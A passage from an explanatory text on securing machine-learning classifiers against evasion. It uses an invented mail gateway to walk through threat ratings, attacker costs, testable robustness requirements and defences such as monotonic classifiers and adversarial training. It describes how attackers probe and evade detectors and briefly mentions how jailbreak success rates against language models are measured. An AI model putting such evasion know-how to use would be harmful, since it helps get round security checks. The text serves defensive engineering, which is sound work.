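The ratings are consistent with the team's view that the mailbox attacker is the more likely of the two. That view would change if somebody published the gateway's software, because the second attacker's knowledge score would fall to 0 and the total to 10, which means high feasibility. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated lane-keeping system. An attack that needed confidential design data had low feasibility, but a version that needed none had high feasibility and did comparable damage.

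Two careful analysts can still get different results. One who considered the unclosed mailbox rare luck might rate the window of opportunity as difficult, which would raise the mailbox attacker's total to 17 and lower the feasibility to medium. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found that analysts understand this factor very differently. The result also depends on the choice of approach. In the simplest of the three, the rating depends only on how the attacker reaches the target, and every attack that needs physical access is rated very low. A sticker on a road sign is hard to classify this way, because the attacker touches the sign but never the car.

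Breier and Hou also distinguish the first attacker, who may need months to develop an attack, from followers, who can copy the published procedure. In one of their examples, a hardware attack scores 27 points for the first attacker but only 11 for a follower with the same window of opportunity, which raises its feasibility rating from very low to high. They recommend basing the rating on the follower, because vehicles stay in use for many years. This also makes sense for evasion, since anyone could have reused the strings that fooled Cylance's product.

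If an attacker can reach a goal in several ways, the standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rated published attacks on car cameras and found that many involving stickers, printed images or specially made objects could have severe or major effects but were low risks. Most of these attacks needed full knowledge of the model, and several also needed special equipment. Some attacks with lasers, projectors or other lights were high risks because they required no knowledge of the system. A team that takes its ratings from research should not rate "the car misreads a sign" as low because one sticker attack is difficult if a projector would have the same effect.

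Standard ratings also leave out whether anyone would notice the attack. Ud din and Ahmed compared their attack with cruder ones that triggered alarms far more often, and the usual calculation gave several of these attacks the same maximum risk. They propose adjusting the risk for measured detection rates. At the gateway, this would distinguish an attacker who sends 500 suspicious files from one who prepares a single file elsewhere.

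### Counting the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include the costs to both attacker and defender. The designer first judges how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's expected gain with the attack's cost. The designer then combines that likelihood with the estimated damage to obtain the risk, and adopts a countermeasure only if the risk justifies its cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers and found that 27% do not mention cost at all. Those that do often overlook the attacker's time and skill.

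Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious common features, not optimising an adversarial example. Since many simpler attacks already get past detectors, he asked, "why prioritize this one?"

Defences also have drawbacks, including lost accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculated when a more resistant model is worth that loss. Suppose a standard model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, and 100 of every 10,000 inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. The model makes 495 errors on the other 9,900 inputs, for a total of 595. A resistant model that was equally accurate on attacks and ordinary inputs would make the same number of errors at 94.05% accuracy. It is therefore worth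 having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the cost of training it.

This calculation assumes that every error costs the same. If a successful attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, it would allow accuracy to fall to about 86.3%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts, but still conclude that many attacks are too unlikely, or too easy to prevent by other means, to justify a resistant model. For the gateway, the ratio of the two costs matters as much as the number of attacks, because one infected computer could cost far more than a delayed invoice.

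In a March 2026 study, *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues measured the attacker's side more directly. They trained four kinds of model on a public collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker could make features look more legitimate. Surface changes, such as to the site's security certificate, cost 1 unit per step, meaning that a criminal could make them within a day. Changes to things like the age of the web address cost 4 units per step because they take weeks or months.

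For each of 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught, a program searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would let the site evade detection. The models' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median cost of evasion was 2 units for each model. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes, depending on the model. Higher accuracy did not noticeably raise the cost of evasion because the same low-cost changes were always available.

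Allagan and colleagues present this as a general limit, which they call a cost floor. If at least half of the detected sites can evade detection with one change at the lowest cost, the median cost can't be higher than that. The proof is simple, and the limit applies to any kind of model, but only if the model meets this condition. With all 30 features, only 31% of sites could evade detection for 1 unit, so the cost floor does not itself explain the median of 2. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem that changing the model would make little difference.

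Removing easy ways to evade detection did help. In one test, the models used eight features, mostly ones that are hard to fake, and the attacker could not make the slowest changes in full. Three of the models then blocked 17–19% of the sites whatever permitted changes the attacker made, but the fourth, a simple linear model, blocked none. The median cost of evasion for the remaining sites was still 2 units because the eight features included the certificate, which was easy to change. Using fewer features also reduced accuracy by about five or six percentage points.

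The collection of websites dates from 2015 and lacks many signals that current detectors use, and the program changed recorded features instead of real pages. Costs are in units of effort, not money. When the researchers doubled the cost of surface changes, the median cost doubled to 4, but the same three features remained the most popular. The order of the costs therefore seems more reliable than their size. It is also doubtful whether every kind of effort fits on one scale. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the effort of poisoning a road-sign classifier but could not combine time, computing power and the number of steps into one figure.

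### The gateway's cheapest route

The gateway's team estimates the cost of two ways to get a malicious attachment delivered. In the first, the attacker probes the gateway through the contractor's mailbox with a tool that alters the file automatically. The tool costs 2,000 euros, or 20 euros per campaign when used in 100 campaigns against different companies. Each attempt costs 1 euro and succeeds 5% of the time, so a success takes 20 attempts on average. In the second, the attacker edits files by hand, and each attempt costs 5 euros in labour and succeeds 10% of the time.

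The team then considers account lockout, which would disable a mailbox after several blocked attachments. It expects this to reduce the success rate of probing to 1%, because the attacker would waste attempts on locked accounts. Lockout would not affect hand editing if the attacker sent a few files to each of several employees. Assuming one success per campaign, the costs are:

| Route | Calculation | Cost per success |
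|---|---|---|
| Probing | 20 + 1 / 0.05 | 40 euros |
| Hand editing | 5 / 0.10 | 50 euros |
| Probing with lockout | 20 + 1 / 0.01 | 120 euros |

Lockout triples the cost of probing, but it raises the cost of the cheapest route only from 40 to 50 euros, because attackers would switch to hand editing. If a delivered attachment is worth 500 euros to them, that increase will not deter them.

By the same reasoning, some measures help only in combination. Suppose another measure halved the success rate of hand editing to 5%, which would raise its cost to 100 euros. On its own, this measure would not raise the attacker's lowest cost, because probing would still cost 40 euros. Combined with lockout, it would raise the cost of the cheapest route to 100 euros. A team that tested each measure separately might therefore reject it.

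These figures are guesses, so the team should check which ones affect the decision. If the attacker could use the tool in only ten campaigns, probing would cost 220 euros per success even without lockout. Hand editing would then already be the cheapest route, so lockout would not raise the attacker's cost. The flat price of 1 euro per attempt is also a simplification. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) proposes a higher cost for inputs that the classifier flags, which would suit a gateway with lockout.

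The table also leaves out transfer attacks, which an attacker can prepare without having any attachments blocked, but which tend to succeed less often. If a transfer attack cost 30 euros per success, neither of the team's measures would have raised the cost of the cheapest attack. The team should estimate what transfer attacks cost before paying for lockout.

The attacker's gain is a poor measure of the company's loss. A criminal might sell access to a payroll computer for 500 euros, while the company spends 50,000 euros on repairing the damage. The team can use the attacker's gain to help judge whether anyone would bother to attack, and the company's loss to help decide how much to spend on prevention.

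## Turning a threat into a requirement that can be tested

Once a team has ranked its threats, it writes requirements for the ones it intends to address. A requirement such as "The model shall be robust to adversarial attack" is too vague to test, because two testers could follow it and reach opposite conclusions. One might add ten words to each of 50 malicious files, find that the gateway blocks them all and report a pass. The other might add a megabyte of text to each file, find that the gateway delivers most of them and report a failure.

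*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that engineers can test robustness to changing conditions only if they have defined the conditions they expect. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) states that a robustness assessment has to specify what is being assessed, the expected behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for acceptance. The sentence above specifies little more than the model being assessed.

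Threat modelling can also lead to vague requirements. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues write in the executive summary of *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (2022) that access to a model "must be restricted and monitored" and that the systems used to train and deploy it must be protected "at all costs". These are sensible aims, but a tester could not tell whether a company had met them.

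The chapter *Security and Privacy* in Kästner's *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) gives a more precise example, in which a classifier that labels an image as violent must keep that label after any change to 5% of the pixels or fewer. This specifies both the changes and the required result. However, testing can only show that the classifier fails the requirement, not that it meets it, unless a formal proof is feasible. A limit on the share of attacks that succeed is easier to test.

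### A template

Engineers often write requirements with a standard sentence pattern or form. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) compared three of these for learned components. EARS, a set of sentence patterns, was poor at expressing uncertainty, and both EARS and Rupp's template had trouble with reasons and limitations. Volere, a more detailed form, handled limitations better, but its categories were too general. For evasion, a team can use nine fields:

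| Field | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected outcome | What the organisation wants to keep safe | The team improves the model's score without making anyone safer |
| Attacker | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access | Testers pick whichever attacker is easiest to simulate |
| Permitted changes | The edits allowed, and what must survive them | A file that no longer does any damage counts as a successful attack |
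| Query budget | How many inputs the attacker can submit and learn from | The result depends on the tester's patience |
| Measure | What testers count, and over which inputs | Nobody can compare two tests |
| Limit | The worst acceptable value | No test can fail |
| False-alarm ceiling | The largest acceptable share of legitimate inputs blocked | A filter that blocks everything passes |
| Response on failure | Who does what if the system exceeds the limit | A failed test changes nothing |
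| Review date | When the requirement expires unless somebody renews it | The team relies on outdated assumptions |

The attacker, permitted changes and query budget are the conditions under which the limit must hold. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends this structure for cameras that degrade in use, treating robustness as a performance requirement with explicit operating conditions rather than as a separate quality.

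### Choosing a measure

**Accuracy under attack** is the share of all inputs that the system classifies correctly while somebody is attacking it. It is a familiar measure, but it can hide a serious problem when attacks are rare. At 98% detection, the invented mail gateway misses 20 of the 1,000 malicious attachments it receives each day. Suppose that a tenth of them start using an evasion that succeeds 60% of the time. The gateway then misses 60 of those 100 files and 2% of the other 900, for a total of

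100 × 0.60 + 900 × 0.02 = 78.

The number of malicious files delivered has nearly quadrupled. If the gateway also blocks 0.1% of clean files, its overall accuracy has fallen only from 99.898% to 99.892%.

**Attack success rate** avoids this problem because it leaves out the clean files, but its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of methods for making language models comply with harmful requests. One study had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but the first figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. For the mailbox attacker, who has 500 tries, it would be over 99%. Reporting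 "1% per attempt" would therefore be very misleading about the gateway's security.

Errors in judging success also distort the rate. Suppose the attacker really succeeds with 10% of files. An automated check recognises 95% of these successes, but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, perhaps because it fails to notice that a delivered file no longer works. The measured rate would be

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%.

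Chouldechova and colleagues show that such errors can make two equally vulnerable systems look different, even if the check has the same overall accuracy on both. Testers should therefore examine a sample of the check's decisions by hand.

**Queries or cost per success** measures how much effort an attack takes. The formula in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* adds an extra cost for flagged queries:

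cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost.

Suppose one attack on the gateway needs 100 attachments, of which the gateway blocks 80, and another needs 400, of which it blocks 20. If each attachment costs 1 euro and each blocked one costs another 10, the first attack costs 900 euros and the second 600. Comparing only the total number of attachments would rank them the other way round. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* recommends reporting both the total and the number blocked so readers can apply their own prices, and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) later presented attacks designed for any ratio between the two costs. An average cost can still mislead if the first success is expensive but anyone can copy it cheaply, as with the strings that fooled Cylance's product.

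**Harm at system level**, such as the number of infected computers or the money lost, is what the company ultimately cares about, and it reflects the whole system rather than the model alone. But serious harm is infrequent and depends on what attackers choose to do, so a month without infections may only mean that nobody tried. It is also a poor basis for deciding whether to release a system, because it can be measured only after release.

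For the gateway, the most useful measure is the attack success rate over the attacker's whole query budget, because the team can test it before release and convert it into files delivered per day.

### Changes that people can see past

For image models, a requirement can use human perception to define which changes the model must tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argued in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They derived two kinds of requirement from this. Under correctness-preservation, the model must be at least as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals. Under prediction-preservation, it must keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, as consistently as it does for barely changed pictures. Testers can check the second requirement without knowing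 the correct labels.

To find the range of changes, Hu and colleagues showed pictures to about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer chose whether it contained a car. The researchers applied eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, and measured the visible difference on a scale from 0 to 1. They found the point at which people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, correctness dropped at 0.84 and consistency at 0.91.

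They tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close. For example, adding noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 99.53% to 99.08%. One model ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed pictures but last for consistency, so the two requirements can expose different weaknesses.

These tests picked changes at random within the human range. A security requirement can use the same range, but testers have to search it for the worst change, as an attacker would. The method also works only if people can judge the input. People cannot recognise malware by looking at a file, so the method would not work for the gateway.

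### The gateway's limits

If s is the attack success rate, the number of malicious files delivered each day is

18 + 100 × s.

Each day, 18 of the 900 malicious files that don't use the evasion get through anyway. At the evasion's current success rate of 60%, the daily total is 78. At 10%, it would be 28, and further improvement could prevent at most 10 more deliveries a day. The team therefore chooses 10% as its limit. It sets the limit as a rate because the number of deliveries depends on how many attackers use the evasion. If half of all malicious files used it, 60 would get through each day even at a 10% success rate.

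The team also has to decide how many clean files it is willing to block. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% blocks 999 of the 999,000 clean attachments each day, and 0.5% blocks 4,995. If a stricter threshold raised false alarms from 0.1% to 0.5% and halved the attack success rate to 30%, the gateway would deliver 48 malicious files a day instead of 78, ignoring any improvement in ordinary detection. It would block 3,996 more clean files to stop 30 more malicious ones, or about 133 clean files for each malicious one, and the attack success rate would still be above the 10% limit.

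The higher rate is even less attractive because it requires more staff. If an analyst needs two minutes to check and release a clean file, 999 files take about 33 hours of work a day and 4,995 take about 167. With eight-hour days, that requires roughly 4 analysts for the lower rate and 21 for the higher. Kästner explains in the chapter *Quality Attributes of ML Components* that estimates of a component's accuracy can show how much human oversight a system needs and whether it is feasible. The team sets the ceiling at 0.1% and looks for other ways to reduce successful attacks.

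Its requirement is as follows:

| Field | Mail gateway |
|---|---|
| Protected outcome | Working malware stays out of employees' mailboxes |
| Attacker | The mailbox attacker, who sees only whether an attachment arrives |
| Permitted changes | Any edit to the file, its name or its format, as long as it still does its damage, looks like a business document and survives unpacking |
| Query budget | 500 test attachments over 20 working days |
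| Measure | Of the malicious files that the gateway blocks unaltered, the share for which the attacker gets a working version delivered within the budget |
| Limit | 10% |
| False-alarm ceiling | 0.1% of clean attachments, counting every check in the gateway |
| Response on failure | Before release, the head of IT security postpones the release or accepts the risk in writing. After release, analysts remove a harmful file from all mailboxes within an hour of identifying it, and the team investigates how it got through |
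| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, the threshold or the attacker's access changes |

The 98% detection rate for ordinary malware remains a separate requirement, so that the team cannot meet the new one by detecting less ordinary malware. The 10% limit is provisional until a trial shows that it is achievable. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) summarises interviews in which Vogelsang and Borg found that requirements analysts needed new skills for machine learning, including judging what performance is achievable before making commitments.

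### Dividing the requirement

The team wrote its requirement for the whole gateway, because the model may not be able to meet it alone. Designers can let the system act on the model's output automatically, or have ordinary code, another model or a person check it first. Kästner discusses this choice in the chapter *From Models to Systems*. Each part then needs its own requirement.

In the chapter *Gathering Requirements*, Kästner separates system requirements, which describe what should happen in the world, from specifications, which describe what a component does with its data. Assumptions connect the two, and together with the specifications they should be enough to guarantee the system requirement. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the same logic to automatic braking. To let pedestrians cross safely, the learned component has to detect the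 crossing, and the controller has to brake when the component detects it. They also assume the crossing is visible.

For the gateway, suppose a second check examines every file that the model passes. If it misses at most 25% of the attacker's files that reach it, the model can pass up to 40%, because 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%. The false alarms have to add up to no more than the ceiling:

| Part | Requirement | Owner |
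|---|---|---|
| Model | Passes at most 40% of the attacker's files and blocks at most 0.08% of clean ones | Head of data science |
| Surrounding software | Stops at least 75% of the attacker's files that the model passes, and blocks at most 0.02% of clean ones | Lead gateway engineer |
| Operations | Finds and closes unused accounts every four weeks, and removes harmful files within an hour | Head of security operations |

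The check must stop 75% of the malicious files that have already fooled the model. A check that stops 75% of all malware might stop far fewer of these files if it relies on the same clues as the model. Testers also have to attack the model and the check together, since the attacker sees only the final result.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a more formal way to derive one component's requirement from the requirements of the system and its other components. The derived requirement states what the other components rely on it to do. Task descriptions often omit this information, and without it engineers discover the problem late, when they test the components together.

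An assumption can fail even when every component works as specified. Kästner's example is a Lufthansa plane that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers slow a plane after landing, and the software was supposed to block them while the plane was in the air. It treated the plane as on the ground if the landing gear carried enough weight or the wheels turned fast enough. In heavy wind and rain, neither was true for several seconds after landing, so the pilot could not engage the reversers in time.

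The gateway's query budget depends in the same way on the four-weekly account review. If the company misses a review, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts instead of 500. Assuming independent attempts, a 10% chance of success over 500 attempts would rise to 19%, even though the model hasn't changed. Closing accounts on time is therefore part of the security requirement and needs an owner, as the model does.

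### Common faults

The limits that teams sometimes copy from research benchmarks may not suit their component. An L-infinity limit of 8, common in image research, is not useful for a PDF. Even for images, a benchmark may cover the wrong range. Hu and colleagues found that a popular one used a narrower range of noise, blur and frost than people can tolerate, but a wider range of brightness. Limits based on human tolerance do not always transfer between datasets either. In the same study, the limit for changes in contrast was 0.77 for one image dataset and 0.63 for another with lower resolution.

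Another mistake is to specify an attacker the system would never face. An early attack that used only a model's decisions needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. At 25 attachments per working day, the mailbox attacker would need about 16 years to send that many. The attacker would also be hard to miss, because even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert defenders, as Eykholt and colleagues note.

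A requirement without a false-alarm ceiling encourages the team to meet its security limit by wrongly flagging more files from honest senders. The ceiling should also be given as a number of files, because 0.5% sounds small but amounts to 4,995 files out of 999,000.

Finally, a requirement may have no owner. The field for responses to failure should name a role whose holder can delay a release, rather than "the team".

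### Accepting the remaining risk

A gateway that meets its requirement would still deliver about 28 malicious files a day, or roughly 10,000 a year, and about 6,600 of those would not involve evasion. The fully informed attacker might succeed much more than 10% of the time. The team considers this attacker less likely, so it decides to measure the attacker's success rate without setting a limit. A manager who is accountable for the losses and can pay for more protection should decide whether the company can accept these risks, rather than the developer who wants to release the model.

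The decision should be in writing. For the gateway, the record would contain:

- the risks that remain, with the measured success rates for both attackers and the expected number of files delivered
- what the testers did not examine, such as file types they left out
- why the company accepts these risks, including the cost of the alternatives
- the name of the person who accepted them, and any conditions
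- the date on which the acceptance expires, and the events that would end it sooner

Most of these points have counterparts in the 44 recommendations of Owotogbe and colleagues for auditing robustness. These include naming who is responsible for risk decisions, reporting limitations and remaining risks, and reassessing robustness when the data, users, attacks, model or operating conditions change. They drew 43 of the recommendations from 74 studies and had 128 practitioners rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied, and nobody has yet tested whether the recommendations improve real audits. The 44th, on components from outside suppliers, came from the practitioners' comments. If the company had bought the gateway's model and could not inspect it, the record should explain how that limits the conclusions.

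According to Bennaceur and colleagues, a team can respond to a failure by altering the system, revising the requirement, or making the assumptions more explicit. In their braking example, failing to stop for a child is a genuine failure, but failing in extreme fog may show that the designers should have excluded such weather. Excluding an attack is harder to justify, because the attacker can keep using it. The gateway's team could reasonably remove the mailbox attacker's feedback from the requirement after closing the mailbox and checking for others like it, but not simply because the attack had succeeded.

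According to the National Law Review, NIST's Cyber AI Profile recommends revisiting risk tolerance more often as AI systems and threats change. The acceptance of the gateway's remaining risk expires on 1 June 2027, the same day as the requirement. If the head of IT security has not renewed the acceptance by then, the remaining risk counts as a failure to meet the requirement, and the company has to reduce the risk or decide again whether to accept it.

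## Choosing design measures that meet the requirement

The evasion against the mail gateway succeeds 60% of the time, and the requirement allows 10%. The team can try to close this gap by changing the model or by adding defences before or after it, and the choice affects how quickly the team can respond to new attacks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* found that engineers could deploy fixes faster if they left a model unchanged and guarded it with separate defences. Replacing a model is slow because other software often relies on the distribution of its outputs. Some systems had to run the old model beside the new one until enough newly processed data had accumulated.

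### Before the model

These measures restrict what an attacker can submit or learn:

| Measure | Attacker it hinders | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling sensors and inputs | One who needs an unusual format or direct access to the input | Some legitimate inputs become unusable | The attack fits an accepted format |
| Limiting queries | One who must try many versions on the real system | Heavy users have to wait | The attacker uses several accounts or a surrogate model |
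| Lockout | One who makes many failed attempts | Honest users lose access after false alarms | The attacker spreads out the attempts |
| Hiding scores | One who uses the score to guide each change | Honest users cannot tell how certain a result is | The attacker needs only the decision, or uses a transfer attack |

Restricting how attackers can supply input can make an attack much harder. If a system accepts images only from its own camera, an attacker must make an object or project an image instead of setting every pixel of an uploaded picture. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* also found that physical attacks on video were unstable, working in some frames and failing in others. A system can treat this inconsistency as evidence of an attack, and some cars on sale already store the road signs they have detected. Adding a depth sensor also helps, because objects that fool depth-based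 vision are more conspicuous and harder to make.

Rejecting invalid inputs is harder because engineers often cannot define "invalid". A car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a poster, but the usual training images do not distinguish printed signs from real ones. Engineers could train another model to reject fakes, but an attacker might fool that model too. The gateway's team has an easier task because it can refuse file types that no department uses and strip scripts from documents. However, a padded document of an ordinary type would still reach the model.

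Marshall and colleagues suggest limiting queries by setting a minimum time between requests. This would barely affect the mailbox attacker, who already spreads 500 attempts over four weeks. With a limit of one attachment a minute, those attempts would take less than nine hours. A minimum interval is more useful against automated attacks that need thousands of queries.

Lockout is useful against attackers who need several attempts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports that the researchers' attacks on deployed systems seldom succeeded the first time, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. It recommends that a system stop processing inputs and revealing results after it receives several suspicious ones. At the gateway, however, an outsider could disable an employee's mailbox by sending it obvious malware. The team could reduce this harm by suspending only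 attachments from outside the company.

An organisation can also keep the model on its own servers. According to Microsoft, malware authors traditionally tested new versions offline against antivirus products until one went undetected. When the model runs in the cloud, they must either skip this testing or do it where Microsoft can watch. They can still practise on a surrogate model.

### Features that are hard to fake

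Inside the model, the simplest measure is to remove features that an attacker can easily change. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, reviewed the yes-or-no features of an existing detector for Windows programs. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, since an attacker can use another server. They kept the files it opens, because malware usually needs them to work. In total, they kept all or part of eight of the 13 feature categories.

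This hinders even an attacker who knows the whole model, but it discards information that helps detect ordinary malware. It also depends on correctly judging what is hard to fake. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures because they thought attackers would struggle to get malware signed by a trusted authority. Microsoft later described several malware families with trusted signatures. Attackers had obtained many of these signatures by impersonating legitimate businesses.

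In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue that attackers can alter almost any feature of a program file by adding useless content, so a detector cannot rely only on features that never change. They instead propose using features that an attacker can easily increase but not decrease.

### Monotonic classifiers

A monotonic classifier never lowers its score when a feature increases. If g is the score and every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then

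g(x) ≤ g(x′).

Suppose a linear filter gives a file 3 points for a suspicious command, subtracts 0.1 for each harmless string and blocks files that score 1 or more. An attacker can add 21 harmless strings to lower the score to 0.9. A monotonic filter has no negative weights, so adding strings cannot bring the score below 3, even if the attacker knows every weight.

The drawback is that the detector can no longer use harmless content as evidence that a file is safe. Incer and colleagues trained and tested a monotonic detector on over a million programs. It caught 62% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 13% less than an unrestricted detector. That false-alarm rate is ten times the gateway's limit, so the team would need a much higher threshold. The 62% figure does not show how much malware the detector would catch at that threshold.

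Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) provide more recent evidence in *More Is Never Less*, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year's apps and updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled ones. Their design, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, so added features cannot cancel out suspicious ones as they can when a model sums the values. The final step has no negative weights, so larger values cannot lower the score. MalSets can also process features that first appear after training, and 85% of the distinct features in the later apps never occurred in the training year.

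None of five kinds of attack evaded MalSets, a monotonic malware detector, including one with full knowledge of the model. Without the monotonic restriction, the same design failed against 96.5% of the fully informed attacks. The restriction lowered ordinary performance, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score fell from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100, a relative loss of 20%. Older kinds of monotonic detector lost 23% to 65%.

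Which version is better depends on how often attackers try to evade detection. When the researchers altered all the malware and included it in the monthly updates, the unrestricted version's score fell to 36.7, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. If attacks are uncommon, replacing the ordinary model would not be worthwhile.

Microsoft runs monotonic models beside its ordinary ones. It added the first to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and later had three. They catch less malware overall, but one of them, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft considered them key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance.

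The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise suspicious content, which Herzog and colleagues left out of scope. It can also fail when an attacker only adds content, because additions can lower some features. For example, if a feature is the proportion of a file made up of a certain byte, adding other bytes reduces it. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites studies that evaded an earlier detector by appending content, even though the detector had only non-negative weights.

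Better features can close some of these gaps. Gimenez and colleagues suggest that if malware can replace one command for opening files with an equivalent one, the detector should count both commands together, so that the swap makes no difference. They also proved that any detector that resists a given set of edits can be rewritten as a monotonic detector with suitable features, but the proof does not help engineers find them.

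### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expressed it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over d in D of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over the training examples, and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. As before, D contains the permitted changes to an input x with the correct label y. The inner part searches for the change that maximises the loss, and the outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered input. Training repeats both parts many times.

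This can hinder even a fully informed attacker who stays within D. The best results come from research on images. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened models, with ordinary models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The most robust models had these results:

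| Images | Largest change to any value (0–255 scale) | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 model therefore still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under attack. Adversarial training causes only some of the lost accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have different designs. Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so unlisted models may do better. The figures for accuracy under attack come from a standard set of attacks, and an adaptive attack might lower them.

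Robustness to evasion attacks has improved substantially, but this has taken a lot of computing power. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% over six years. They also found that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that the methods of the time would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness.

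Much of the computation in adversarial training goes to the inner search, which usually takes several steps for each training example. A single step takes less computation, but the model may suddenly lose its robustness during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), this happened in half the runs of a fast method. With a safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a small model reached 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A method that used several steps did better but took several times as much computation.

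Adversarial training often fails when the attacker makes changes that the training did not cover. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten hardened CIFAR-10 models using more than one measure of the size of a change, and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Similarly, *Mal2GCN* reports that training a malware detector on one method of altering malware protects it against that method but leaves it open to new ones. The gateway's attacker can edit files in many ways, so the team would have to keep adding training examples.

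### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change by an attacker can alter only a limited share of these labels.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a change the vote can tolerate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. The label cannot change if the L2 norm of the attacker's change is less than

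R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A change of size r moves the input by r/σ standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount, so the two labels become equally probable when r = R.

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −2.326, so

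R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 297 on the 0–255 scale. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the guarantee would cover a change of 100 to all three values of one pixel (an L2 norm of 173), but not a change of 8 to every value (443). If the vote were less decisive, with pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, R would fall to 0.42 and the guarantee would cover neither change.

More noise increases R for the same probabilities, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct labels for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. Certification is also slow, taking thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method. At 10,000 runs per attachment, the gateway would need 10 billion runs a day. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for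 Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster, which would still leave about a billion runs a day.

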